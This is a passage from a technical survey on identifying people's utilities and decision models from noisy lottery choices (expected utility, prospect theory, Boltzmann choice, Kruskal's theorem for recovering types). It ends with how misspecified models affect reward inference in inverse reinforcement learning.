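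Nora values a chance p of winning $x at p · x^0.756. Paul values it at p^1.32 · x, which is Nora's value raised to the power 1.32. Raising positive numbers to the same positive power keeps them in order, so they rank all one-prize lotteries identically. For example, both think a 50% chance of $100 is worth $40. But for Nora $100 is 1.69 times as good as $50, while for Paul it is twice as good.

As with the household's deductible, the difference matters to an adviser. Both Nora and Paul would take $45 for sure over a 50% chance of $100. The sure $45 is the right choice for Nora, but if Paul's weighting is a mistake, he would do better with the gamble, which pays $50 on average.

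The same thing happens with any utility u and weighting function w, as long as the utility of winning nothing is zero. Raising both functions to the same positive power leaves the ranking of one-prize lotteries unchanged. Unless the researcher already knows the weighting function, choices between these lotteries cannot determine how curved the utility is, whatever the prizes and probabilities.

A lottery with two prizes can distinguish the models. Suppose a lottery pays $100 or $50 with equal chance. Nora averages the two utilities, which makes the lottery worth about $74 to her. Paul counts the first $50 as certain and gives the other $50 a weight of 0.40, so the lottery is worth about $70 to him. If a researcher offers $72 in exchange, Nora will keep the lottery and Paul will take the money. The second prize helps because it makes the value of the lottery a sum, and raising a sum to a power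 is not the same as raising each part to that power.

### The common-ratio test

In the best-known test of expected utility, a person first chooses between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000. The researcher then divides both probabilities by four, so the second choice is between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000.

Under expected utility, dividing the probabilities by four also divides both values by four, so whichever option was better stays better. Prospect theory, with the parameters that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, predicts a switch:

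| Option | Weight on the prize | Value of the prize | Value of the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for sure | 1 | 1,148 | 1,148 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | 0.607 | 1,478 | 898 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | 0.291 | 1,148 | 334 |
| 20% chance of $4,000 | 0.261 | 1,478 | 386 |

The person takes the sure $3,000 in the first pair and the chance of $4,000 in the second. The weight on the larger prize falls by 39% when its probability drops from 100% to 80%, but by only 10% when its probability drops from 25% to 20%.

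The common-ratio test is based on the independence axiom, which separates expected utility from its rivals. Suppose someone prefers lottery A to lottery B. They are then offered two mixtures, one containing A and the other B, and each gives a third lottery C with the same fixed probability. The axiom requires them to prefer the mixture that contains A. Expected utility always satisfies the axiom because C adds the same amount to the expected utility of both mixtures. In the test, C is a certainty of winning nothing, and each mixture gives C with probability 75%.

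Paul passes this test even though he distorts every probability, because both pairs contain only one-prize lotteries, which he ranks exactly as Nora does. To detect the distortion, the researcher has to mix in an outcome other than winning nothing. Both Nora and Paul prefer $41 for sure to a 50% chance of $100. Suppose the researcher mixes each option half and half with $100 for sure. The $41 becomes an equal chance of $100 or $41, and the gamble becomes a 75% chance of $100. Nora still prefers the option that contains the $41. Paul values that option at about $65 and the other at $68, so he switches and violates the axiom.

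Switching in the common-ratio test is evidence against expected utility, but even someone with the 1992 weighting function may not switch. They switch only if the utility of $3,000 is between 0.61 and 0.90 times that of $4,000. With the 1992 exponent of 0.88, the ratio is 0.78, so the person switches. With an exponent of 0.3, it would be 0.92, and the person would choose the $3,000 option both times, as an expected-utility maximiser might. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) also finds that many combinations of prizes and probabilities produce no switch under prospect theory.

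### When one model contains another

When all the outcomes are gains and the weighting parameter γ is 1, prospect theory is the same as expected utility with a power utility. A person who obeys the independence axiom and has a power utility therefore fits both models, and no further choice between gains will show which is correct.

This is harmless because both models give the same utility. The earlier conditions require models that fit the behaviour to agree about the reward, so a list can identify what someone wants without identifying their decision model. Rank-dependent utility and prospect theory also make the same predictions from the same utility when every outcome is a gain and both models measure gains from the same starting point.

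But the larger model must itself have only one solution. With one-prize lotteries, rank-dependent utility with a free weighting function fits Nora's choices either with her own utility and no distortion or with Paul's utility and his distortion.

Researchers can hide this problem by their choice of formula. The one-parameter weighting function from 1992 is a pure power of p only at γ = 1, so fitting it to one-prize choices gives unique estimates. For both Nora and Paul, these are a utility of x^0.756 and no distortion. The fit is perfect for both, but the utility is wrong for Paul.

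### Measuring utility and consistency together

Nora and Paul made no errors, but real people do. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) cites evidence that people are consistent in about 75–85% of risky choices. Noise adds another unknown, the consistency parameter c, but it also lets the researcher infer from choice rates how much better one option is than another.

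Suppose the only possible outcomes are $0, $50 and $100. Setting the utility of $0 to 0 and that of $100 to 1 leaves two unknowns, the utility m of $50 and the consistency c. Say a person with Boltzmann choice picks $50 for sure over a 50% chance of $100 in 73% of cases. The logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is 1, so under expected utility

c · (m − 0.5) = 1.

Many pairs of numbers satisfy this equation, for example m = 0.6 with c = 10. The researcher then raises the chance of $100 to 80%, and the person picks the $50 in 38% of cases. That gives

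c · (m − 0.8) = −0.5.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.3c = 1.5, so c = 5 and m = 0.7.

Halving the probabilities in the first pair would not have helped. The choice between a 50% chance of $50 and a 25% chance of $100 gives 0.5c · (m − 0.5), which contains the same product of unknowns as the first equation.

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, proves a general condition for expected utility with Boltzmann choice. With K possible outcomes, lottery choices determine all the utilities and c together if two things hold. First, the lotteries offered must include K lotteries, none of which is a weighted combination of the others (with weights that add up to 1 and may be negative). Second, the sets of options must link these K lotteries in a chain through shared lotteries. In the example, the sure $50 appears in both pairs and links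 them. The pair with halved probabilities shares no lottery with the original pair, so the chain is broken.

Chen and Liu give a version that is easy to check. Each pair of options has a row listing the differences between the two options in the probability of every outcome except $0. The maximum-likelihood estimates of c and of the utilities at the listed outcomes are unique if the number of independent rows is one less than the number of outcomes, including $0, and the choices are not so erratic that random guessing fits them best. The rows for the two useful pairs are (1, −0.5) and (1, −0.8), which are independent because neither is a multiple of the other. The row for the pair with halved probabilities is (0.5, −0.25), which is half of the first row and so does not add to the number of independent rows.

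Both results assume expected utility. Prospect theory with γ = 0.61 fits the same two choice rates perfectly, but with m = 0.55 and c = 8. This means $50 is only 55% as good as $100, compared with 70% under expected utility. The pair with halved probabilities, which was useless for measuring utility, distinguishes the two models. Expected utility predicts that the person will choose the chance of $50 in 62% of cases, and prospect theory predicts 38%. A researcher therefore needs some pairs to measure utility within each model and others to tell the models apart.

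Meeting the condition does not guarantee a precise estimate. Helzner simulated a design that met it, with 15 lotteries over three outcomes, and compared it with the same number of choices in which the probabilities also had to be inferred. The lotteries narrowed the range of uncertainty around the utilities by less than 1%.

### More risk-averse, yet likelier to gamble

These results also assume that the noise formula is right. The usual formula can have a strange consequence, which Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, illustrate with a choice between $5 for sure and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. They use the utility function

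u(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r),

where r is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. (Nora's is 0.244.) A higher r makes the gamble less attractive, and above about 0.19 the person prefers the $5. With Boltzmann choice and c = 1, however, the chance of choosing the gamble falls and then rises again:

| Coefficient r | Chance of choosing the gamble |
|---|---|
| 0 | 87% |
| 0.3 | 35% |
| 0.75 | 22% |
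| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 39% |

Apesteguia and Ballester (2014), in *Discrete Choice Estimation of Risk Aversion*, prove that for this family of utility functions, and for any pair in which one option is clearly riskier, the chance of choosing the riskier option rises with risk aversion above some level. They trace this to the shape of the utility function. As it becomes more curved, the utilities of different amounts move closer together. Boltzmann choice treats a small difference in utility as a near-tie, so it predicts that a very cautious person will choose almost at random.

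A person who takes the gamble 33% of the time could have a coefficient of 0.32 or 2. Other lotteries can distinguish the two values if the noise formula is correct. If the formula is wrong, the estimate will be off, with the largest errors for cautious people.

Apesteguia and Ballester compared the usual formula with a random-parameter model, in which the coefficient r varies from one choice to the next. In that model, greater risk aversion always makes a person less likely to choose the riskier option. Using the choices of 253 people in an earlier experiment, they estimated r at 0.66 with the usual formula and 0.75 with the random-parameter model. For the most risk-averse people, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. If these coefficients applied to the prizes alone, a coin flip between $10 and $100 would be worth $39 to the average person under the usual formula and $37 under the random-parameter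 model. For the most risk-averse people, it would be worth $24 and $19. Both models used expected utility, so the estimates differ only because the models treat noise differently.

Sung and Wincelberg (2026) prove in *Risk Aversion Reversals* that estimating a separate amount of noise for each person doesn't solve the problem for the two most common families of utility functions. In their example, Anne has a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.8 and little noise, while Bob has a coefficient of 0.3 and more noise. Given $10 for sure or an equal chance of $4 or $16, Anne chooses the sure amount 65% of the time and Bob 62%. If all the amounts are tripled, Anne chooses it 69% of the time and Bob 74%, so the model now predicts that Bob is more cautious. The reversals remain even if the noise also varies smoothly from one pair of options to another.

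Both remedies have drawbacks. In its pure form, the random-parameter model predicts that a risk-averse person never picks the riskier of two options with the same average payoff, since no risk-averse value of r would favour it. Researchers usually add a small chance of a random slip to allow for such choices. Sung and Wincelberg prefer to keep the noise and change the utility function, for example to a sum of two standard curves. This avoids the reversals under some forms of noise, but it restricts the form of the reward to suit the noise formula.

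The noise formula can also make two models seem distinguishable when the choices do not distinguish them. If Nora and Paul apply Boltzmann choice to the cash value of each lottery, they choose between one-prize lotteries at identical rates. If they apply it to their own utilities, the rates differ because the gaps between their utilities differ. A researcher who used this difference to tell Nora from Paul would be relying on an assumption about where the noise enters.

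### Violations that noise can imitate

Noise alone can make a person who follows expected utility look as if they violate it. Suppose someone whose choices follow the Boltzmann model picks $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000 in 80% of cases. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the utility gap by four, so they pick the $3,000 option only 59% of the time. If the errors are independent, this person switches from the $3,000 to the $4,000 option in 33% of trials and the other way in 12%. This imbalance looks like a systematic violation of the independence axiom.

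Even with this kind of noise, someone who prefers the $3,000 option will choose it more than half the time in both pairs. Echenique and Tserenjigmid therefore recommend a "strong" test, which counts a violation only when the more popular option changes between the pairs. They prove that the strong test does not wrongly reject expected utility under a wide range of noise models, including any in which the person picks the better option more than half the time.

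The "weak" test, which looks for any difference between the two choice rates, is valid under a different model of noise, random expected utility, in which the person has a new utility function on each occasion but always maximises its expected value. Dividing the probabilities by four then changes none of the individual decisions, so the two rates must be equal. A fall from 80% to 59% would refute this model but fit Boltzmann choice. Echenique and Tserenjigmid consider random expected utility the more faithful version of the theory, partly because Boltzmann choice allows obvious mistakes. The person in the earlier example, with c = 5, would choose a 50% chance of $100 over a 55% chance of $100 about 44% of the time, which is implausible for someone who sees the two side by side.

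*On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* finds that a researcher can let the whole preference vary and also drop expected utility under one extension, but not under a broader one.

The 2026 paper starts from the known result that choice rates reveal how often each expected-utility preference occurs. This remains true after adding disappointment aversion, which gives extra weight to outcomes worse than the lottery's overall value. It may not hold for the wider "betweenness" class, which requires only that a mixture of two lotteries rank between them. In one example, two different collections of preferences give identical choice rates for every set of options. They differ only in how often choices occur together. One particular combination of two choices never occurs under the first collection and occurs half the time under the second. A researcher could see this difference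 only if the same preference governed both choices.

The evidence for the common-ratio effect looks different under different tests. Echenique and Tserenjigmid cite a survey of 143 studies of the effect, 78% of which reported results consistent with it. Under the strong test, 41% of the studies show the effect and 7% show the reverse.

But most such studies pool many people, and a group can fail the strong test even if every member follows expected utility with Boltzmann noise. Suppose 60% of a group choose the sure $3,000 in 88% of cases and the other 40% almost never choose it, so the overall rate is 53%. After the division by four, the two rates become 62% and 12%, and the overall rate drops to 42%. The majority choice has switched even though nobody's preferences have changed. Echenique and Tserenjigmid accept that pooled data are useful only to the extent that people share preferences,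 so some of the 41% could come from mixed groups. Repeated choices by the same person would avoid this problem.

### Choices and valuations

A researcher can also run the common-ratio test by asking for amounts of money. The first question is which sure amount is as good as an 80% chance of $4,000. The second is which prize, at a 25% chance, is as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. Expected utility requires the same answer to both questions. Prospect theory with the 1992 parameters predicts about $2,270 for the first and $3,530 for the second.

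In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) asked 900 people online paired questions of this kind and found no systematic difference in the direction that prospect theory predicts. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that noise can distort valuations too. If the noise affects utility, a curved utility function turns symmetric errors into lopsided errors in dollars, and an expected-utility maximiser's average answers can be almost any two amounts. Counting how often one answer exceeds the other is safer, but it can mislead when the errors in the two answers are related.

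The two sides disagree less about the same participants' choices. When Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied the strong test to these choices, the effect and its reverse each appeared in 10% of cases. The prizes and probabilities covered a wider range than in older studies, which had concentrated on numbers likely to produce a switch. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) then mapped people's preferences across such a range and found regularities that no leading alternative to expected utility explains. A test that uses one well-chosen set of prizes and probabilities can therefore favour prospect theory even if the theory fails for others.

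Choices and valuations can also conflict even when preferences are stable. Suppose a gamble is worth $20 to someone, and a researcher wants to know whether they prefer $22 for sure. If their stated valuations vary around $20 with a standard deviation of $2, they will value the gamble below $22 in 84% of cases. If their choices are noisier, with a standard deviation of $8, they will choose the $22 only 60% of the time, so they seem to like the gamble more when choosing than when naming a price.

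O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, worked out which disagreements stable preferences allow. If a person's errors are symmetric, both of that person's rates must lie on the same side of 50%. Group averages are much less restricted. Even under the paper's strongest assumptions about how people and their errors vary, half of all conceivable pairs of rates remain possible.

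O'Donoghue and colleagues re-examined 323 earlier experiments and another 424 from McGranaghan and colleagues. In 80–90% of them, the pair of rates was statistically consistent with stable preferences. Economists had long taken such disagreements between the two methods as a sign that people have no stable preferences, or that one of the methods is biased.

That test is weak because so many patterns of behaviour would pass it. The newer data allowed a stronger test because they included choices and valuations by the same people. Assuming that preferences and errors follow normal distributions, O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. Choices showed more risk aversion than valuations in about half of the groups and less in the other half. People tended to be more cautious in choices when comparing a sure amount with a two-outcome lottery, and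 more cautious in valuations when the lottery had three outcomes.

Those rejections could also mean that the normal distributions are wrong. But the pattern matters for separating Nora from Paul, because that requires detecting a difference of only $4 in the cash value of a lottery with more than one prize. If a researcher measures one-prize lotteries by choices and two-prize lotteries by valuations, the researcher could mistake a difference between the methods for a difference in the decision model. Using the same method for both kinds of lottery removes that risk only if the method's errors do not depend on the number of outcomes.

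## Proofs: recovering types from the choices of a group

Telling Nora from Paul takes many choices from each of them, because real answers are noisy and their valuations of the same lottery differ by only a few dollars. Few people leave a record that long. On the website LM Arena, for example, visitors say which of two AI models gave the better answer, and its January 2024 dataset held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each (Aiyer and Shao, 2026, *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*). Many large datasets are also anonymous, so nobody can tell which answers came from the same person (*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, 2026). Researchers therefore pool the answers and try to work out what kinds of people the group contains.

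A type is a set of people who choose alike, such as everyone who follows expected utility with the same utility function and is equally consistent. A researcher may want to know what share of the group belongs to each type, how each type behaves, or which type a particular person belongs to. Someone predicting the effect of a new tax needs only the shares and the behaviour. Knowing that 60% of households misjudge their risks doesn't help much in advising one household, because the adviser needs to know that household's type.

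### One choice from each person

Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Behavioral Types*, start with the least informative case, where the researcher sees only how many people chose each option. They write it as

p = Mπ.

Here p lists the share of the group that chose each option, and π lists the unknown share of each type. M has one column per type, giving the rates at which that type chooses each option.

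The researcher knows which options each type might choose and which it never would. Kops and colleagues prove that the type shares are generically identifiable exactly when every type can be matched to a different option that it might choose. "Generically" means that any exceptions are so rare that choice rates drawn at random would have no chance of hitting one. If only one matching is possible, there are no exceptions. If none is possible, the shares are not identifiable for any rates in M.

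A canteen that serves bean stew, beef and omelettes illustrates their three-type example. Vegans choose only the stew, vegetarians choose the stew or an omelette, and meat-eaters might choose anything. If each type must be matched to a different dish it might choose, vegans get the stew, vegetarians get omelettes and meat-eaters get beef. This is the only possible matching, so the shares of the three types are always identifiable.

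Suppose 50% of a group's orders are stew, 20% are beef and 30% are omelettes. Meat-eaters choose beef 40% of the time, omelettes 40% and stew 20%, and vegetarians split evenly between stew and omelettes. Only meat-eaters order beef, so they must be half of the group. Their omelettes make up 20% of all orders. The remaining omelettes, 10% of all orders, come from vegetarians, who must be 20% of the group. The other 30% of the group are vegans.

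This calculation used the actual rates in M, and different rates would give different shares from the same orders. If meat-eaters chose beef 80% of the time and the other two dishes 10% each, they would be 25% of the group, with 55% vegetarians and 20% vegans. Kops and colleagues describe their approach as needing only qualitative knowledge. The pattern of possible choices is enough to show that the equation has a single solution, but in their proof they solve for π with M given, so a researcher who knows only the pattern cannot calculate the shares from one set of orders.

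If the canteen replaced the omelettes with chicken, vegans and vegetarians would always order the stew. No matching would exist, and no number of orders could separate the two types.

An exception can arise when several matchings exist. Suppose the vegans now lapse half the time and order beef, and order stew the other half. Vegetarians still split evenly between stew and omelettes, and meat-eaters now order 50% stew, 25% beef and 25% omelettes. A hundred vegans and a hundred vegetarians then order exactly what two hundred meat-eaters would. A small change in the meat-eaters' rates would usually remove the problem, so the result still counts as generic.

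The matching condition is easy to meet for a candidate list. Boltzmann choice gives every option some chance, so a matching exists whenever there are at least as many options as types. Each utility function counts as a separate type, so expected utility with ten possible levels of risk aversion needs at least ten options. But decision models can produce the coincidences that count as negligible in a "generic" result. For example, people like Nora and Paul choose at identical rates when they apply Boltzmann choice to the cash values of one-prize lotteries. Any split between the two types then fits the data, even though a matching exists.

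When two types choose an option at nearly the same rate, their shares are also hard to estimate from real samples. If one type chooses the safe option 62% of the time and the other 65%, an error of one percentage point in the group's rate changes the estimated share of each type by 33 points. In a sample of 1,000 people, chance alone typically moves the group's rate by about 1.5 points.

### Two answers from the same person

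When a group splits evenly between A and B, everyone might be choosing at random, or half might always choose A and half always B. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous answers fit both explanations and everything in between.

Asking each person twice can distinguish a group that chooses at random from one in which half always prefer A and half always prefer B. A scores +1 and B scores −1. If a person's errors on the two occasions are independent, they average out when the two scores are multiplied, so the covariance between first and second answers equals the variance of people's lasting tendencies across the group. This is 0 for the first group and 1 for the second. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it violates the independence assumption and will look more decided than they are.

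Two answers from each person show how much people differ, but not what types they belong to. For example, two answers per person can't distinguish the following two groups, who choose between a safe and a risky option. In the even group, half of the people choose the safe option 70% of the time and half choose it 30% of the time. In the lopsided group, a fifth choose it 90% of the time and the rest 40%.

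| What the researcher counts | Even group | Lopsided group |
|---|---|---|
| Safe choices, one answer each | 50% | 50% |
| People who chose safe both times, two answers each | 29% | 29% |
| People who chose safe exactly twice, three answers each | 31.5% | 27.9% |

The groups can be told apart only if each person gives at least three answers. A thousand people giving three answers each would usually be enough to tell which group they came from, but a million people giving two each would not.

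### Kruskal's theorem

The general version of this result comes from the mathematician Joseph Kruskal. The researcher records each person's choices on three occasions and makes a three-way table of how many people made each combination of choices. Kruskal's theorem gives a condition under which only one set of type shares and choice rates could have produced the table. The table then also determines M, so the researcher no longer needs to know it in advance.

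Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, state the condition as

I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2,

where r is the number of types. Each I measures how well one occasion separates them. It is the largest number such that, in any set of that many types, no type's choice rates are a weighted combination of the others'. In the original canteen, all three types are separate in this sense, so three lunches give 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, and the condition requires 8.

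Two occasions are not enough to recover the types, even with many options on each. The table of choices on two occasions is a matrix, and the types' choice rates are factors that multiply to give it. Many different factors can give the same matrix, just as 12 is both 3 × 4 and 2 × 6. Comparing the number of unknowns with the number of independent entries in a table doesn't reliably show whether the solution is unique. Allman and colleagues mention a case with three types and four yes-or-no questions, where the table has 15 independent entries for 14 unknowns, but infinitely many solutions still fit.

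A yes-or-no question can separate at most two types, so three such questions give only 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, which is enough for two types but not for three. Allman and colleagues solve this by bundling questions. Two yes-or-no questions together have four possible answers, so a bundle of two can separate three types. Five questions make two such bundles with one question left over, which gives 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, enough for three types. In general, 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 yes-or-no questions are enough for r types, again with rare exceptions, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a hundred types, 15 questions are enough.

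Kops and colleagues combine Kruskal's theorem with their matching condition to let a researcher check, from the pattern of possible choices, whether three occasions are enough to recover the types. The recovered types are unlabelled, because swapping two labels leaves the table unchanged. In the canteen example, the type that never orders beef or omelettes is clearly the vegans. With a list of candidate decision models, the researcher has to name each type by finding which model fits its choice rates, and several may fit.

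The theorem makes two demanding assumptions, that the researcher knows how many types there are and that the choices of people within a type are independent from one occasion to the next. "People who follow expected utility" would not count as one type if some were more cautious than others, because someone who answered one question cautiously would be more likely to answer the next one cautiously too.

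Even perfect knowledge of the types leaves some doubt about which type a person is. In the even group, someone who chose the safe option all three times has a 93% chance of belonging to the cautious half. For someone who chose it twice, the chance is 70%. Adding other people to the data doesn't change either number, but asking the same person more questions would.

### Two linked choices and a range of prices

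Economists can recover types from only two linked choices if they observe those choices at many different prices and assume more about how people decide. Barseghyan and Molinari (2023), in *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare*, prove this for a list of two models, expected utility and Yaari's dual theory. The dual theory keeps utility linear and distorts the probabilities, as Paul does. Each model has a single parameter, which can follow any smooth distribution across households, so the result allows for infinitely many types.

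Each household chooses a deductible for collision damage and another for other damage to its car, such as theft. The proof uses households that take the cheapest option in both. At certain combinations of prices, an expected-utility household about to leave this package would upgrade its collision cover first, whereas a dual-theory household would upgrade its theft cover first. A small change in the price of collision cover then moves only expected-utility households in or out of the package. The share of households that move shows how common expected-utility households are at the level of risk aversion where they switch. Repeating this across the full range of prices gives their share at each level of risk aversion, and adding up these shares gives the total share of households that follow expected utility. With collision choices alone, the same price change would move both kinds of household.

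The proof requires prices to be unrelated to tastes once the risk of a claim is taken into account. Each household must also have the same preferences in both kinds of insurance and evaluate each kind separately. Barseghyan and Molinari allow for households that overlook some of the options, but this requires further assumptions about which ones they notice. They also point out that they cannot use their data to distinguish a dual-theory household from one that is wrong about its risk, though an adviser might want to treat the two differently.

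### When anonymous choices are enough

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that if everyone in a group follows expected utility without error, the group's choice frequencies determine the whole distribution of preferences. Researchers do not need to link each person's choices together, or to see choices from every possible set of lotteries.

Lin's *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) explains why this works. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people prefer both A to B and C to D. Asking the two questions separately and anonymously won't reveal this, but the researcher can instead offer a choice of four lotteries, each decided by a coin flip: A or C, A or D, B or C, and B or D. By the independence axiom, a person who follows expected utility picks "A or C" exactly when they prefer A to B and C to D, so one anonymous choice reveals both preferences.

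Without the independence axiom, this method fails, because a person's choice between A and B can depend on what the other side of the coin offers. Lin shows what can go wrong using weighted utility, in which a prize can count for more or less than its probability:

V = Σ pᵢ g(xᵢ) u(xᵢ) / Σ pᵢ g(xᵢ).

The function g gives the extra weight of each prize. If g is the same for all prizes, this is expected utility.

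Lin's example has three prizes, which could be $0, $50 and $100, with utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1. It includes these two pairs of lotteries:

| Pair | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| High | 50% chance of $100, otherwise $50 | 75% chance of $100, otherwise $0 |
| Low | 50% chance of $50, otherwise $0 | 25% chance of $100, otherwise $0 |

In one group, called the mixed group, half the people give the $50 prize a weight of 0.5 and half give it a weight of 2. The other prizes have a weight of 1. For someone with a weight of 0.5, the safer option in the high pair is worth 0.625/0.75 = 0.83 and the riskier one 0.75. In the low pair, the safer option is worth 0.17 and the riskier one 0.25. This person therefore chooses the safer option in the high pair and the riskier one in the low pair. Someone with a weight of 2 makes the opposite choices.

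In the steady group, people switch between the two weights depending on whether a lottery is better or worse than $50 for sure. Half of them use 0.5 for the better lotteries and 2 for the worse ones, so they play safe in both pairs. The other half do the reverse and gamble in both. (Strictly, their preferences belong to the broader betweenness class.)

In both groups, half of the people choose each option in each pair. Lin proves that the frequencies also match for every other set of lotteries with these prizes, so no amount of anonymous data can distinguish the groups. But an adviser would need to know which group a client comes from. For a client who chose the safe option in the high pair, the adviser should choose the safe option in the low pair if the client is from the steady group, and the gamble if the client is from the mixed group.

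### Groups that only look like expected utility

Lin also constructs a group whose choice frequencies exactly match those of a group of expected-utility maximisers, even though no member follows expected utility. With three prizes, each lottery is a point in a triangle, and expected-utility maximisers are indifferent along parallel lines. Lin's group members instead follow weighted utility, in which the lines fan out from a point outside the triangle. Lin spreads the members' points evenly around a circle and makes preference equally likely to increase in either direction around each point. The members violate the independence axiom in different ways, and the violations cancel out across the group.

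If a group's choice frequencies are inconsistent with expected utility, some members must violate it or make errors, but consistent frequencies don't show that anyone follows it.

The constructed group is odd because its members disagree about which prize is best. If everyone agrees on the best and worst of three prizes, and nobody chooses a lottery that is plainly worse than another, only one distribution of weighted-utility preferences can fit the anonymous frequencies. These assumptions are reasonable when the prizes are money. But they don't guarantee a single distribution in the broader class, because everyone in the steady and mixed groups satisfies them.

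Lin does not cover rank-dependent utility, which is on the usual candidate list, so these results don't establish whether anonymous choices are enough to recover types under that model.

Linking choices solves the problem for weighted utility with three prizes, even without the assumption about plainly worse lotteries. The researcher only needs to know how often people make each combination of choices across any three pairs of lotteries. Two indifferences locate the point where a person's lines meet, and one strict preference shows the direction in which preference increases. For other theories, linking any number of choices would always recover the distribution of preferences, but Lin considers it far-fetched to assume that much data.

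### More people or more answers each

Anonymous answers can mislead even a researcher who only wants to know what is best for the group on average. Suppose 70% of people value A one unit above B, and 30% value B three units above A. On average, B is better by 0.2 units. With Boltzmann choice and c = 1, the majority choose A 73% of the time and the minority 5% of the time, so A wins 53% of the comparisons. A larger sample would only make the 53% estimate more precise. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also concludes that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous preferences when people differ.

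Aiyer and Shao worked out how many times each person must compare the same two options before a researcher can rank options by their average value. The number grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average value between any two options, so halving Δ adds a fixed number of comparisons per person. The obvious method is to estimate each person's values within their allowed range and average the estimates. It can need a number of comparisons per person that grows with 1/Δ², because the estimates are biased and adding people does not remove the bias. These results assume that everyone has the same known consistency c.

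Response times are another possible source of information. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* uses them to measure how strongly people prefer one option, and from that to estimate the average preference from anonymous data. The method depends on a further model of how people reach decisions, which would have to be added to the candidate list.

Someone testing a candidate list with a fixed budget should therefore usually ask fewer people more questions. Kruskal's theorem does not depend on a particular decision model, so it applies to rank-dependent utility and prospect theory as well as to expected utility, provided that the number of types is finite and known. But the theorem recovers only how each type chooses. If all the questions were about one-prize lotteries, Nora and Paul could still appear to be a single type, however many they answered. The researcher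 also still has to rule out reversed planners by assumption.

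## Proofs: what happens when the true model is not on the list

The proofs so far assume that each person follows one of the listed decision models. If the true model is missing, the fitting procedure still returns whichever listed model and reward fit best, because it does not include an option to reject the whole list.

For example, if expected utility is the only model on the list, more one-prize choices from Paul just make the researcher more certain that his utility is x^0.756, although it is linear in money.

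Boltzmann choice is especially prone to this because it fits almost any behaviour in a single environment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the reward the researcher finds need not be the person's own. Steinhardt and Evans make the general point that a model can predict behaviour well and still be wrong about the values behind it.

### Mistakes that leave the reward intact

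In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which wrong models still lead to the right reward. Let f be the model that the researcher assumes and g the one that the person follows. The researcher sees the behaviour g(R), where R is the true reward, and looks for a reward R′ such that f(R′) = g(R). The assumed model is robust to this mistake if, for every R, every R′ that fits is equivalent to R. The definition also requires that f would lead to an equivalent reward if it were correct, and that f can produce any behaviour that g can.

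Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weak standard requires the same plans to be best under both rewards, while the strict standard requires the whole ranking of plans to be the same. They prove that two rewards meet the strict standard exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, potential shaping, and shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes that leave the action's average reward unchanged.

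The proofs rely mainly on a short lemma. The assumed model is robust to a departure from it exactly when the person behaves as the model predicts for a reward equivalent to their true one.

The optimality model, in which people never make mistakes, tolerates no departures. A researcher who uses it treats every action a person ever takes as tied for best, so someone who picks A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10% would seem indifferent among the three. All rewards with the same best actions produce the same behaviour in this model, so the researcher would infer from any change in behaviour a reward with different best actions. Under the strict standard, the model usually fails even when it is correct, because the best actions do not show how the others rank.

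Boltzmann choice does better. Under the weak standard, it tolerates exactly those planners that give every action some chance and give the best actions the highest chance. The equal-errors model is one such planner. A researcher who assumes Boltzmann choice when the equal-errors model is true still correctly infers that A is the favourite, but gets the comparison between B and C wrong.

The strict standard allows the Boltzmann choice model to be wrong only in its consistency parameter c, an error that just rescales the inferred values. It allows maximum causal entropy, the version of Boltzmann choice with a reward for varied choices, to be wrong only in the weight on that reward.

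Most sensible models should depend on the scale of the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a model that ignores scale and responds smoothly to the reward must produce the same behaviour for every reward. Shrinking any reward towards zero would leave the behaviour unchanged, so, because the model responds smoothly, that behaviour must match the behaviour for a reward of zero.

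The reward's scale can still matter for an assistant that copies the person's noisy way of choosing, because it must weigh reward against variety. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the loss from a wrong consistency parameter grows with the square of the error, so halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter.

The weak standard's condition excludes many of the biases that a candidate list is meant to cover. A strong bias can make someone usually choose an option that is not best for them, and a researcher who assumes Boltzmann choice will then infer the wrong favourite. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann choice harmed inference far more than the biases did.

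### Wrong discount rates and wrong beliefs

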